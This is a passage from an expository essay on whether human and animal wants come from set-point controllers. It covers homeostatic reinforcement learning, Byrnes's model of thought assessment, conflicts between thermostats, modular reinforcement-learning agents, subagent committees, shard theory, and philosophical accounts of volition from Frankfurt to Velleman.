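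A more basic difficulty arises if the activity of hunger neurons represents the distance from the set point. Most of the reward would then arrive when a mouse saw its food, before it had eaten anything. Given the 2025 findings, the mouse would also suffer a loss when someone removed the food, even though its energy stores were still intact.

The theory still works if reward depends on the distance between the set points and the state the animal expects to be in. Keramati and Gutkin had already moved partway toward this by letting an animal estimate a food's effect from its taste. If the mouse sees food and then fails to eat it, the neurons should become active again, which would count as a loss and give the mouse a reason to eat. That seems plausible, but reward then depends on the animal's expectations, and a mouse with mistaken expectations could get plenty of reward while its body lacked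 what it needed.

### Must an animal feel a need before it changes what it wants?

Homeostatic reinforcement learning explains how a thirsty animal learns to want water. It is less clear whether an animal will want a remedy it has never tried while in need of it. For example, a walker might have tried rehydration salts at home, in good health, and found them disgusting. Years later, she sweats all day on a mountain and is short of salt for the first time. She might now want the salts in her rucksack, or she might have to taste them again to discover that they have become pleasant.

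Bernard Balleine and Anthony Dickinson developed the idea of *incentive learning* from experiments on this question. In one kind of experiment, rats with little appetite learned to press a lever for a particular food. Later the experimenters made them hungry and let them press the lever without giving them any food, so that they could learn nothing new from pressing it. Hunger made the rats press more only if they had previously eaten that food while hungry, away from the lever. The rats seemingly had to eat the food while hungry to learn how good it was in that state.

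In 2013, Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge reported what people now call the Dead Sea salt experiment. A lever appeared in the cage just before rats received a squirt of extremely salty water in the mouth, and the rats learned to shrink from it. The researchers then used drugs to make them severely salt-deficient, a state the rats had never experienced, and brought out the lever again without any salt water. The rats approached it at once, and sniffed and nibbled at it.

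Taken at face value, the salt experiment shows that a need can change what attracts an animal even if the animal hasn't felt that need beforehand. But the two results may be compatible, because they concern different behaviour. Robinson and Berridge's rats approached a lever that signalled salt, and nothing they did to the lever affected the salt. Balleine and Dickinson's rats had learned to do something to get food. The walker on the mountain might feel drawn to the sachet when she sees it, and still not think of walking an hour to a shop to buy one.

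The needs for salt and calories also differ. Salt has an unmistakable taste, and rats seem to inherit an appetite for it that appears when they run short. Calories have no single taste, so an animal may have to learn which foods relieve hunger.

A finding about dopamine, a chemical messenger that helps animals learn from reward, bears on this dispute but doesn't settle it. According to *A hypothalamic circuit links hunger to mesolimbic dopamine to drive feeding*, stimulating AgRP neurons in mice strengthened the dopamine response to food, but not to a plastic tube. When the food was an unfamiliar chocolate pellet, the response was modest at first and much larger once the mice had experience with it. So hunger apparently adds to the appeal of foods an animal already knows. But the researchers stimulated the neurons on both occasions, so it is unclear whether the mice had to eat the pellets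 while hungry or whether eating them at any time would have been enough.

### Byrnes's model of how the brain grades thoughts

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, has proposed a model that would explain the rats' behaviour in the salt experiment. He divides the brain into two parts. The *learning subsystem* includes the cortex, striatum, hippocampus and cerebellum. Its circuits produce little of use at birth and learn from experience. The *steering subsystem* consists mainly of the hypothalamus and brainstem, and genes determine most of its wiring. It has its own sources of information about pain, hunger, tastes, looming shapes and the like.

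According to an essay in the magazine Asterisk, it is hard to explain how inherited circuits could respond to ideas people acquire during their lives. Genes can't contain a circuit for "café" or "colleague". Yet a hungry office worker may want to go to a café, and most people mind what their colleagues think of them.

Suppose a man gets hungry and thinks of walking to the café for some cake. In Byrnes's model, his cortex produces this thought, and a large set of circuits called *Thought Assessors* responds to it. Each has learned to predict one signal in the steering subsystem, so one might predict a sweet taste while another predicts goosebumps. Byrnes guesses that there are hundreds or thousands of these assessors, mostly in and around the striatum. One predicts the thought's *valence*, which is how good or bad the thought is overall.

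The steering subsystem combines these predictions with what it senses about the man's body to give the thought a final valence. If the valence is clearly positive, the thought lasts, brings up related thoughts and can start him walking. If it is clearly negative, the thought gives way to another, perhaps that he has a deadline at five. Both parts of the process improve with experience. If the cake is stale, the assessors will predict less pleasure from that café next time, and his cortex will produce the idea less often.

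Byrnes thinks that people and other animals compare many options in this way, one after the other, because the cortex can't hold two complicated thoughts at once. He cites Adam Johnson and David Redish (2007), who recorded neural activity in rats at a fork in a maze and found that it corresponded first to one path and then to the other. Like Powers and colleagues, he compares the process to the way bacteria swim, which he sees as its distant ancestor. But in his model, a new thought takes the place of the random turn, and the animal can reject the thought without moving.

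In the model's account of the salt experiment, the lever has a bad learned valence because it has always come before a horrible taste, but a different assessor predicts salt. When a rat is short of salt, the steering subsystem responds to this prediction and overrides the bad valence, so the rat approaches the lever before it has learned anything new. A learner that kept only a single score for how good or bad each object had been in the past couldn't do this. Within the model, Balleine and Dickinson's rats might have behaved differently because no assessor had yet linked their particular food with relief from hunger.

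Some parts of this are well supported. Stimulating particular cells in the hypothalamus makes a mouse hungry, and Chen and Macosko (2026), in *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, list similar results in rodents for thirst, itch and nausea. They also review recent atlases of the mouse brain, in which deep regions such as the hypothalamus and brainstem have the greatest variety of cell types. The cortex and cerebellum have far more neurons but fewer types. Chen and Macosko argue that a division between steering and learning would produce this pattern, because each inherited drive needs its own circuit, while a general learning system can grow by adding more cells of the same types.

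Their argument has not been peer reviewed, and it supports the division better than it supports the rest of the model. Swallowing alone, they say, involves dozens of muscles and constant coordination with breathing. A brainstem that handled hundreds of such routines would need many kinds of cell even if it never evaluated a thought. The Asterisk essay cites a 2023 paper from Fei Chen's group to present the same variety of cell types as evidence for Byrnes, so it adds little independent support.

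The Thought Assessors and the final verdict on each thought are Byrnes's hypothesis. The essay treats his work sympathetically but describes the theory as "far from validated in its details", and Byrnes presents it as his current view, not as a consensus among neuroscientists.

If Byrnes is right, Ilio is partly right too. Hunger and thirst could still come from controllers, which would influence which thoughts survive. But the man at his desk wants cake because of a prediction about cake, which his cortex had to bring up first. Some of the inherited circuits in the model also aren't controllers. Byrnes thinks that people laugh, for example, when the steering subsystem detects slight signs of danger in an otherwise safe situation, as when someone tickles a baby. This reaction depends on a combination of conditions and doesn't hold any quantity steady.

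### Company, curiosity, status and compassion

Loneliness is probably the social feeling most like hunger. The essay in Asterisk describes work from Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard, which identified circuits in the mouse hypothalamus behind what the researchers call social homeostasis. Isolation puts a mouse in an unpleasant state, which makes it seek company and interact more when it finds some. A controller with a set point for company would produce this kind of need, which builds with deprivation and subsides with contact. The set point presumably differs between people, since some enjoy a weekend alone and others find it unpleasant.

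Curiosity fits this account less well. A set point for a moderate amount of novelty would explain why bored people look for something new and overwhelmed people go back to something familiar. This is more plausible than a drive to keep surprise as low as possible, which would lead people to sit in dark, quiet rooms that few can stand for long. But a set point for novelty doesn't explain why someone who receives an anonymous letter wants to know who wrote it and would not be satisfied by an equally surprising fact about something else.

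If people had a set point for status, they could have too much of it and would then try to lose some. This does happen, as when a newly famous author stops giving interviews, although she may be protecting her privacy or her time. But many people seem to want more status however much they have. It would be very hard to tell by watching them whether they want as much as possible or have a controller whose set point is permanently out of reach.

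Chen and Macosko state that the steering subsystem encodes compassion and curiosity as innate drives, just as it does hunger. They also cite case studies of people who felt despair, shame or extreme generosity when doctors stimulated the midbrain or hypothalamus. These cases suggest that those regions can trigger complex social feelings. They don't show that people regulate generosity around a particular value, because a feeling can be triggered without being regulated.

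A compassionate nurse wants her patient to be free of pain, and her perceptions are only her evidence about whether he is. If her compassion were instead a set point of zero for the suffering she perceives, she could satisfy it by leaving the ward, and people do sometimes deal with distress by looking away. But she would be upset to learn that her patient had been in pain after she went home. She would also refuse a pill that made her falsely believe he was comfortable, though it would bring the suffering she perceives to zero at once.

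## What happens when controllers conflict

The nurse who worries about her patient also gets hungry, tired and cold. If a separate controller is behind each of these states, the controllers will sometimes drive her toward actions she can't perform at the same time. Ilio's image of thermostats in a fighting dance allows for such conflicts but doesn't explain how they are resolved.

### Two thermostats in one room

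Suppose Ann and Raj share an office, and each has brought in a unit that can both heat and cool. Ann sets hers to 18 °C and Raj sets his to 24 °C. Each unit's output is its gain, k, multiplied by its error. The outputs are in degrees of warming, so a negative output means cooling. If d is the temperature the office would have with both units off, the actual temperature is

x = d + k1(r1 − x) + k2(r2 − x)

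where r1 is Ann's set point and r2 is Raj's. Collecting the x terms on the left gives

x = (d + k1 r1 + k2 r2)/(1 + k1 + k2)

If d is 21 and both gains are 10, then x = (21 + 180 + 240)/21 = 21. Ann's unit produces 30 degrees of cooling and Raj's produces 30 degrees of heating, so the office is the same temperature as it would be with both units off.

| Gain of each unit | Office with both off (°C) | Actual temperature (°C) | Output of Ann's unit | Output of Raj's unit |
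|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 21 | 21 | −30 | 30 |
| 10 | 11 | 20.52 | −25.2 | 34.8 |
| 100 | 21 | 21 | −300 | 300 |
| 100 | 11 | 20.95 | −295 | 305 |

The units aren't useless, though. When the weather turns cold enough to bring an unheated office down to 11 °C, Ann's unit eases off, Raj's works harder, and the temperature falls by only half a degree at the lower gain. One unit with a set point of 21 °C and a gain of 20 would do precisely the same, because the two outputs always add up to

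k1(r1 − x) + k2(r2 − x) = (k1 + k2)(R − x), where R = (k1 r1 + k2 r2)/(k1 + k2)

R is the average of the two set points, weighted by gain. If Raj doubled his gain to 20 while Ann's stayed at 10, R would rise to 22 °C.

A researcher who applied Powers's test for the controlled variable would conclude that something in the office was keeping the temperature near 21 °C. She would be right, though neither unit has that set point. Anyone who calls the pair goal-agnostic has to explain why it resists the weather so firmly. She would have to check the electricity meter to discover that two units were working against each other.

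The same ambiguity would arise with people. A man who talks a moderate amount at parties might have a moderate set point for talking. Or he might have a strong drive for attention and an equally strong fear of looking foolish, and he would then talk just as much but end up exhausted.

When d lies halfway between the set points and the gains are equal, each unit's effort is the gain times half the difference between the set points. If both units become ten times more sensitive, a difference of 0.6 degrees therefore produces as much effort as a difference of 6 degrees did before. Powers and colleagues draw the same conclusion about people who work together. The more important a shared goal is to them, and the more skilful they are, the smaller the difference in how they see it needs to be to bring them into conflict.

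### When the effort builds up

So far, each unit's output has depended only on its current error. Engineers often make a controller add up its error over time instead, because this removes the small error that a plain loop always leaves. Such a unit would bring the temperature to exactly its set point if it were alone in the office.

Suppose both units now work this way, each adding one degree of output per minute for every degree of error. Their total output changes by (18 − x) + (24 − x) = 42 − 2x each minute, which is zero only when x is 21, so the office settles at 21 °C whatever the weather. But the gap between the two outputs grows by (24 − x) − (18 − x) = 6 each minute, whatever the temperature. At a steady 21 °C, each unit pushes 180 degrees harder after an hour than at the start.

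Real units have a maximum output. If Ann's has a maximum of 100 degrees and Raj's 150, hers will reach its limit first. His will then climb to 103, and the office will warm up to 24 °C while hers goes on cooling at full power. If both have a maximum of 100, they cancel each other out and neither can do more. Between 18 and 24 °C, the office is then as warm as the weather makes it, although either unit alone would have kept it steady.

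Powers and colleagues describe internal conflict similarly. They say it effectively takes both controllers out of service and may escalate, depending on how the controllers are organised. One relevant factor is whether error accumulates. The gradual heater in the tracking models doesn't escalate without limit, because it moves toward the output that its present error requires and stops there.

### Controllers that set other controllers

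In Powers's theory, conflict usually arises between higher-level controllers, which act on the world only through lower ones. He and his colleagues arrived at this arrangement through a puzzle about reflexes. If a doctor taps the tendon below a patient's knee, a spinal reflex resists the stretch in the muscle. The same reflex should resist when the patient decides to bend his leg. Powers's solution is that the brain changes the reflex's set point, and the reflex itself then moves the leg. This is simpler than a mechanism that switches off the reflex whenever the brain needs the muscle.

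Powers proposed that the whole nervous system is a hierarchy of controllers. A controller at any level gets the perception it needs by adjusting the set points of the level below, and only the lowest controllers work the muscles. For example, someone who wants to visit her aunt needs to hear the doorbell ring. To hear it, she needs to feel the button under her finger, and to feel that, she needs her arm in a certain position. The current version of the theory has eleven levels, from the intensity of a sensation, through levels such as relationships and sequences, up to principles and "system concepts", such as a person's idea of herself or of physics. Powers and colleagues call the levels tentative, especially the highest.

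This is how the theory explains where set points come from, and how a person can be in conflict while every part of her works properly. Suppose Ann and Raj give up their units and share one thermostat, which averages the settings they send it. Ann chooses 18 °C and Raj chooses 24 °C, so it holds the office at 21 °C, which is too warm for Ann and too cold for Raj. Replacing the thermostat would not help either of them, because it already works properly.

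Powers and colleagues give the example of someone who wants to be a good person and believes that good people are both firm and accommodating. She will usually find a way to be both. But a woman with an abusive partner may want to stay out of love and for the children, and also want to leave for her own sanity and safety, and no halfway position meets both aims.

Such conflicts should end through reorganisation, the random rewiring that continues while some vital quantity is away from its set point. Powers and his first co-authors adapted the idea in 1960 from the cyberneticist Ross Ashby's account of trial and error. According to the theory, reorganisation tends to follow attention, which tends to settle where the person feels stuck. That is the wrong place, just as the thermostat was the wrong thing for the engineer to replace. The woman might rehearse what she would pack or tell the children,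 but the changes need to happen among the aims that make both staying and leaving seem necessary.

### The therapy and the critics

Timothy Carey developed a therapy from this idea called the *Method of Levels*. The therapist asks about whatever is on the patient's mind and listens for signs of a background thought, such as a remark about what she has just said. The therapist then asks about that thought, to move her attention up to the level where the conflicting set points originate, so that reorganisation can resolve the conflict.

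The evidence Powers and colleagues cite for the therapy in 2011 is thin. Of the four studies they name, one was a first step toward checking whether therapists were following the method, and another examined a single patient. They acknowledge that some of their proposals about therapy are speculative and that more research is needed. Robert Griffiths and colleagues later ran a randomised trial with people in a first episode of psychosis, mainly to find out whether a larger trial would be feasible.

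Even a large, successful trial would provide little evidence about controllers. Powers and colleagues cite evidence that therapies built on different theories have similar effects, and hope that conflict and reorganisation are the process common to them all. But if therapies work about equally well whatever their theory, a patient's recovery is weak evidence for any one theory.

The best-known criticism of control theories in psychology comes from Albert Bandura and Edwin Locke, who both studied motivation. In 2003 they argued that people create gaps between how things are and how they would like them to be, as well as closing them. A runner who has finished a marathon in under four hours may decide that next year she will do it in 3:45. Unlike a thermostat, she has created a new gap after closing the old one.

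Defenders reply that the hierarchy was designed for this. The runner may have a higher controller for something like being an athlete who improves, and it reduces its own error by raising her target. This answers the claim that a control system could never create an error for itself. But it has the same weakness as the supposed controller for embarrassment at the concert, because a defender can always add a level to explain an awkward case. To make the reply convincing, someone would have to test for the higher quantity directly. If the runner controls her sense of improvement, learning that last year's course was a kilometre short should make her do something about it. Powers and colleagues say the test can be used on quantities like this, and cite a 1999 study that applied it to people's self-images.

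In a study by Jeffrey Vancouver and colleagues, people playing a logic game tended to do worse after becoming more confident. A control theorist would expect this, since a player who thinks she is close to the answer sees less error to correct. Bandura and Locke also disputed this finding, pointing to a large body of research in which confidence goes with better performance. Both might be true, since confidence could encourage people to take on harder tasks and also lead them to put less effort into a task they have already chosen.

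### When one action has to win

A temperature of 21 °C is a compromise between targets of 18 °C and 24 °C, but many choices have no useful middle option. A cyclist heading for a tree can pass it on the left or the right, but averaging the two would take her straight into it.

The brain therefore needs a way for one action to exclude another. *Subagents, akrasia, and coherence in humans*, an essay on LessWrong, describes a model by Peter Redgrave, John McHaffie and others in which much of this happens in the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain. In the essay's account, many brain systems send the basal ganglia "bids", which are signals for or against particular actions. The basal ganglia send back signals that inhibit the systems behind the weaker bids, until one action is strong enough to go ahead.

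A toy version shows how this differs from the office. Suppose each system's signal is its own strength minus twice the other's signal, and can't fall below zero. A woman is eating lunch on a terrace, and her eating system has a strength of 10. A wasp then gives her escape system a strength of 15. Since 15 − 20 is below zero, the escape signal stays at zero and she keeps eating. If a fire alarm raises the escape system's strength to 25, its signal becomes 25 − 20 = 5, which cuts the eating signal to 10 − 10 = 0. The escape signal, no longer inhibited, then rises to 25, and she leaves.

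Unlike Ann's unit, the losing system in this example has no output, so the woman doesn't strain against herself. She is also slow to switch, which keeps her from dithering between lunch and escape. But what she does depends on what she was doing before. If she had already been running from the wasp, her appetite of 10 would not have been enough to bring her back to the table, even though both strengths are the same as when she stayed in her seat.

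This model could explain how two drives produce one act, though the act may be unwise. Someone who has decided to stop looking at his phone when he is bored may still find it in his hand. According to the essay, the old habit's bids have more weight because it has been rewarded many times. The essay describes *akrasia*, acting against one's own better judgement, as disagreement between parts of the mind about what to do. *Willpower, Human and Machine* gives a similar account, in which a planning system competes with older instincts. The winner depends on fixed rules and on how much reward each has brought in the past. The essay presents this only as its author's best guess.

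One part may also have to influence another indirectly. The essay on akrasia quotes a story by Marvin Minsky, a pioneer of artificial intelligence. When he was getting sleepy while working on a problem, he kept himself awake by imagining that a rival, who had never taken any interest in it, was about to solve it. Minsky thought people have to resort to such fantasies because they would soon wear themselves out if they could simply switch off sleep.

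People can also make choices without simultaneous bids competing. In Byrnes's model, people consider thoughts one at a time, so what a person does depends partly on the order in which things occur to her. If she thinks of the café first, she may be at the counter before she remembers the sandwich in her bag.

### A separate learner for each need

Keramati and Gutkin's theory deals with conflict before the animal considers any action, by combining all the deficits into one distance and rewarding the animal for reducing it. The alternative is to use a separate learner for each need and combine their results only when the animal has to act. *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues, 2022) compared the two in a simulation.

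Their agents moved around a grid with four resources, each most plentiful in a different place. Each agent had an internal level for each resource, with a set point of 5. The levels started at 0.5 and fell slowly, and each rose when the agent stood where that resource was. An agent could see only the nine squares around it and had 30,000 steps to learn. If it stayed in the best place for one resource, its levels of the other three would fall.

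One kind of agent had a single neural network and received the combined reward. The other had four smaller networks, with about the same number of adjustable connections in total. Each network received a reward for only one need and learned to estimate how good each move was for that need. The agent added the four estimates for each move and usually made the move with the highest total.

As a simplified example, suppose the square to the left has plenty of water, the one to the right has plenty of food, and the one ahead has some of both.

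| | Left | Ahead | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water module's estimate | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| Food module's estimate | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| Total | 5 | 6 | 4 |

The agent goes ahead, which neither module ranked first. A rule that let the strongest single estimate win would have sent it left.

The modular agent reached stable levels sooner and needed far less random exploration. Programmers usually make a learning agent act at random at first so that it discovers more than one way to get a reward. The single learner improved as Dulberg and colleagues lengthened this random period, but the modular agent matched or beat the best single learners with almost no random moves. The researchers suggest that pursuing one need also leads the agent to explore in ways that serve the others. While the water module has the most influence, the agent goes to places where the food module may learn something new.

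Halfway through another run, the researchers set the fourth level to 20, a value the agents had never encountered, and held it there. The modular agent kept its other three levels steady, but the single learner's other levels were badly disturbed and didn't clearly recover.

This probably has as much to do with the reward formula as with learning. The single agent's distance was the square root of the sum of the fourth powers of its deviations. Suppose three of its four levels are each off by 1, and it corrects one of them. If the fourth level is at its set point, the distance falls from √3 to √2, for a reward of about 0.32. If the fourth is stuck at 20, its deviation of 15 adds 50,625 to the sum, and the same correction earns only about 0.002. The modular agent would earn 1 in both cases. So if the stuck level stayed in the formula, as the description suggests, the single agent got almost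 no reward for looking after the needs it could still meet.

That could be an argument for modules, since people sometimes have needs that go unmet for long periods. A grieving man still gets thirsty, and would be in trouble if grief made water a hundred times less rewarding. But a different formula for the combined reward might have protected the single agent too.

A longer study by the same group, *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), extended the comparison to various environments. The modular agents again explored without outside help and coped with changes in their surroundings, and they held up well as the number of needs increased. The study suggests that these advantages may explain why people have so often described themselves as having several selves. Later work has made the task more lifelike. *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement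 Learning (CTCS-HRRL)* (2024) discusses these modular agents, and its own agent keeps foraging in an unfamiliar environment to maintain its internal state.

These simulations show that separate learners can be useful, which is a reason evolution might have favoured them, but not that brains have them. *Modeling sensory-motor decisions in natural behavior* applies modular learning to human behaviour, partly because a single learner has too much to keep track of. If four needs can each be at any of ten levels, a learner that treats every combination separately has 10,000 cases to learn, while four learners that each handle one need have 40 in total. Modules are therefore convenient for a modeller even if the brain doesn't use them.

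Adding up the estimates also requires measuring all needs on a common scale, which modules were supposed to make unnecessary. Dulberg and colleagues mention doubts about whether the brain has such a scale. Without one, a 5 for water might not be worth the same as a 5 for food, and the sum would make no sense. A module whose estimates were all ten times too large would nearly always determine the choice. Dulberg and colleagues acknowledge that coordinating modules is a problem, and suggest that another learner might adjust each module's weight.

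### Committees and contracts

A group can also give each member a veto. John Wentworth, who writes about the theory of agents, once argued on LessWrong that a committee like this describes many systems better than a single utility function does, and suggested that people are among those systems.

The idea depends on *incomplete preferences*. A woman who lives in Leeds turns down a move to Bristol, but if she had been living in Bristol she would have turned down a move to Leeds. This needn't mean that she is indifferent between the two, since a small bonus would then persuade her to go, and it doesn't. Wentworth's committee would explain it as follows. Leeds has the better job and Bristol has her family, and one part of her blocks any move that is worse for her work, while another blocks any move that is worse for her family life. She stays wherever she happens to be. (The trouble and expense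 of moving might explain it just as well.)

Wentworth later changed his mind. *Why Not Subagents?*, which he wrote with a colleague called David, uses the example of the two of them sharing a pizza. Wentworth likes pepperoni best, then mushroom, then anchovy. David likes anchovy best, then pepperoni, then mushroom. They start with one pizza, get random offers to swap it for another, and accept only if both agree. If they have mushroom, Wentworth vetoes anchovy, and if they have anchovy, David vetoes pepperoni.

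No utility function fits the pair's choices. They never swap mushroom for anchovy or anchovy for mushroom, so a utility function might give the two toppings the same number, and do the same for anchovy and pepperoni. But then mushroom and pepperoni would also have the same number, and both men prefer pepperoni.

They can do better by signing a contract in advance. With some probability, John gives up his veto on going from mushroom to anchovy, and with another probability, David gives up his on going from anchovy to pepperoni. They choose the probabilities so that they get anchovy as often as before, but pepperoni more often and mushroom less often. On the scales in the post, pepperoni is worth one point more than mushroom to each man, so if ten per cent of their outcomes shift from mushroom to pepperoni, each gains 0.1 points on average.

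The members have a reason to sign further contracts as long as such gaps remain, and once none remain, a single utility function describes the group. Wentworth and David conclude that such a committee tends to become a single utility maximiser. They present this as an intuitive argument, not a full proof, and discuss several difficulties with it. For instance, if the members disagree about which offers are likely to come up, no such contract may appeal to both.

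The argument is also harder to apply to people because a controller such as thirst can't make agreements. A person can sometimes bargain on behalf of her conflicting aims, as when she agrees to take the Leeds job for two years and then move nearer her family. The post mentions that evolution might also have built in some bargains beforehand. But inherited controllers that can't foresee future offers can't reach new agreements. And if the committee is only a way of describing the woman's choices, there may be no separate parties in her who could gain from a deal.

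The behaviour of Ann and Raj's units depends heavily on the rule for combining them. With unlimited power, they act like one controller set to 21 °C, and the pair's behaviour is in no way incomplete. When both accumulate error and have reached the same maximum, they let the weather determine the office temperature between 18 and 24 °C and resist only outside that range. A committee with the same two set points and a veto for each member would behave the same way.

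### Influences without set points

Controllers, modules with drives and committee members all have a fixed standard by which they could judge any situation. *Shard theory*, which the AI alignment researchers Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed in 2022, assumes no such standard. In their account, rewards strengthen whatever thoughts and actions came just before them. Over time this builds up many learned influences on a person's decisions, called *shards*, each active only in situations like those in which it formed.

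Suppose a child often gets a bun from a bakery on the way home from school. Thirty years later, the smell of the same bakery makes him want a bun, although he has just had lunch. On days when he takes a different route, he doesn't think of buns at all. If he had a controller for buns, its error would instead grow the longer he went without a bun, and he would eventually go looking for a bakery.

This seems to describe many everyday wants better than a set point does, including the boredom that leads someone to pick up a phone. It is also partly compatible with Ilio's idea that wants come from internal thermostats. The bun was first rewarding because the child was hungry, so a controller may have helped create the shard even if it plays no part in what the man wants now.

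Shard theory is vague about what happens when several shards are active together. Their effects might add up, like the estimates of Dulberg's modules, or the shards might inhibit one another or block certain plans outright. Each possibility would lead to different behaviour. The theory also shares a weakness with the more permissive versions of control theory, since a researcher can propose a new shard for every new situation.

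### Taking turns

Cognitive neuroscientists often object to the impression all these accounts can give, that a person contains several small agents, each working on its own plans. They argue that people mostly pursue their goals one at a time. Making a plan with several steps seems to occupy much of the brain's shared capacity for attention and working memory, and a person can make only one such plan at a time. The goal that guides the planning changes, as when a man working on his tax return starts thinking about supper. But while he plans supper, no other part of him is planning how to get him back to the tax return.

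Some behaviour does look like one controller plotting against another. A woman who is trying to save money may order a pizza quickly, before she has time to think about the price. If the objection is right, she has just learned to avoid that thought because it has spoiled pizzas for her before. Avoiding it takes no more foresight than pulling a hand away from something hot.

The objection is strongest against subagents that reason and bargain, and much weaker against controllers, which don't need to plan. The man's body keeps regulating his temperature and water while he thinks about tax, and hunger probably grows in the background until it interrupts him. In Redgrave's model, many systems compete at once, although only one action goes ahead. People may well have many needs competing in parallel for a planner that works on one thing at a time.

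If Ann's and Raj's units ran on alternate days, with high gains, the office would be close to 18 °C one day and close to 24 °C the next, and neither unit would waste energy counteracting the other. Some people's behaviour looks more like this than like a steady compromise. For example, a man might eat almost nothing on weekdays and far too much at weekends. A researcher who recorded only his average intake might conclude that he had a moderate appetite.

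## When a controller's output counts as a person's volition

When a woman walks out of a dark cinema into the sun, her pupils shrink to limit the light reaching her retinas. If she then runs for a bus, her heart speeds up to supply her muscles with oxygen. Controllers probably cause both changes, but the only thing she wills is the running. So even if all volitions come from controllers, as Ilio suggests, something must distinguish them from controllers' other outputs.

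Philosophers have mostly distinguished actions from other movements by their causes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a common answer in the time of Descartes and Hobbes was that actions result from desires, volitions or acts of will, and a modern version replaces these with intentions. This excludes movements of the pupils, but it doesn't help much with desires that people disown.

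Suppose a prisoner named Nora refuses food until the authorities release a friend they are holding without trial. On the ninth day, a guard leaves a bowl of soup in her cell. She badly wants it but pushes it away. If she had eaten it, a desire would have caused that too, and she would have lifted the spoon on purpose. Yet many people would say that the refusal was her own doing, and that if she had eaten, her hunger would have overcome her.

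### Wanting to be moved by a desire

Harry Frankfurt (1971), in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, explains cases like this through desires about desires. Nora wants to eat the soup and also wants to refuse it, and she wants to be moved by the desire to refuse. Frankfurt uses "will" for the desire that actually moves someone, and "second-order volition" for wanting a particular desire to be one's will. Despite its name, a second-order volition is a kind of desire, not the willing of a particular act. Nora has the will she wants if she pushes the soup away, and one she doesn't want if she eats it.

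Frankfurt compares three drug addicts with equally irresistible cravings. The first hates his addiction, fights it and always loses, and can sensibly say that he takes the drug against his will. The second, whom Frankfurt calls a *wanton*, doesn't care which of his desires moves him, though he may reason very well about how to get the drug. The third is delighted to be addicted and would restore the craving if it faded. Frankfurt thinks this man takes the drug of his own free will, even though he couldn't have stopped. A wanton in Nora's cell might organise the strike just as cleverly as she does, without caring whether hunger or politics prevailed.

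Frankfurt's view allows controllers to be the source of a person's will, since he thinks that prior causes could determine that someone has the will she wants. In Powers's hierarchy, higher controllers adjust lower ones. Nora would need a higher controller that senses which of her desires is moving her, compares it with the one that is supposed to move her, and reduces any difference, perhaps by turning her eyes away from the soup. Minsky's fantasy about his rival could be the output of a controller like this.

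It is much harder to explain why that controller would represent Nora. Gary Watson (1975) objected in *Free Agency* that second-order desires are only more desires, so they add contenders to a conflict without giving any of them special authority. A person could be a wanton about her second-order desires too. Frankfurt had expected this and replied that someone can commit herself to a desire so decisively that no further question arises, but Watson thought this stopped the regress at an arbitrary point. The objection is even stronger against controllers. An office block might have a controller that holds the monthly fuel bill near a target by changing the setting of every thermostat. It is a level above the thermostats, but nobody would think it expresses what the building really wants.

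Watson distinguishes instead between what someone desires and what she values. Her values are roughly the principles and ends that she would defend, when calm and honest with herself, as part of a good life. On his account, Nora usually starts by asking what is worth doing, not which of her desires should win. Her hunger can conflict with her values because it persists whatever she concludes. Watson isn't hostile to appetite, and points out that most people would feel a loss if tasteless capsules replaced both hunger and meals.

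A controller could be built to follow Nora's judgement, but its set point would not be a judgement, because the controller would maintain a foolish set point as firmly as a wise one.

### Plans as set points chosen in advance

Michael Bratman argued in 1987 that an intention is not just a combination of desires and beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* discusses the role of intentions in planning, as well as in starting and guiding an act. Nora decided last week to refuse all food until her friend is free. When the soup arrives, she doesn't reconsider, because the decision settled the question. The decision also raises smaller questions, such as how to get enough salt and who will tell the newspapers.

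This is much like programming the heating on Sunday for the rest of the week, and controllers come closer to what Bratman asks for than to anything in Frankfurt or Watson. But plans also have to fit together. Suppose Nora has promised the chaplain to share a meal with the other prisoners on Sunday. As soon as she remembers the promise, she can see that one of her plans has to change. Two heating units with different settings for Sunday don't conflict until Sunday, when they start working against each other as Ann's and Raj's did. Neither unit registers a clash before there is an error to correct.

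A hierarchy could detect the clash early if some level sensed imagined outcomes. Powers thought controllers could run on remembered perceptions instead of current ones, so his theory allows this. Most of the explanation would then come from how Nora imagines and compares futures, and little from the loop.

In later work Bratman also suggested an answer to Watson's objection. People have policies about how much weight to give their desires, and Nora's policy is to give hunger none when she decides whether to eat. In his view, such a policy can represent her because it holds her thought and conduct together over time, so it doesn't need a higher rank. A slow, high-level controller might have much the same effect. However, a woman with anorexia may also organise her weeks around refusing food, and feel after she recovers that the illness had controlled her. Stability alone doesn't seem to make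 a policy hers, whether or not a controller provides that stability.

### Where the agent went

In a 1992 paper quoted in Jennifer Hornsby's *Agency and Alienation*, David Velleman described the difficulty as one "of finding an agent at work amid the workings of the mind". On the usual account, two mental states cause Nora's arm to push the bowl: her desire to free her friend and her belief that the strike will help. Nora herself seems to be merely the place where this happens. Velleman thought this account was adequate for people who are in some way absent from what they do, such as someone who says afterwards that it was her resentment speaking, but that it left out what happens when a person acts fully as an agent.

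Velleman's remedy was to add another motive, the desire to do whatever one has most reason to do. Suppose Nora's hunger has a strength of 10, her resolve has a strength of 8, and this motive adds 5 to whichever side has the better reasons. If the reasons favour refusing, she refuses, because that side now totals 13 against 10. Velleman thought the motive could play the agent's part because nobody can set it aside and still act for reasons. His *The Possibility of Practical Reason* (2014) develops the related idea that action has a *constitutive aim*, something that makes an act succeed simply as an act. He came to identify this aim with self-understanding. Nora thinks of herself as a hunger striker, so she would find her own behaviour hard to understand if she ate the soup.

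A controller for self-understanding would sense the difference between what Nora expects herself to do and what she is doing, and act to reduce it. But it could reduce the difference just as well by changing the expectation. If she decided that she was the kind of person who gives up on the ninth day, eating the soup would make sense. Velleman's agent needs to be guided by reasons, and a loop that only keeps behaviour and self-description consistent could succeed without responding to them.

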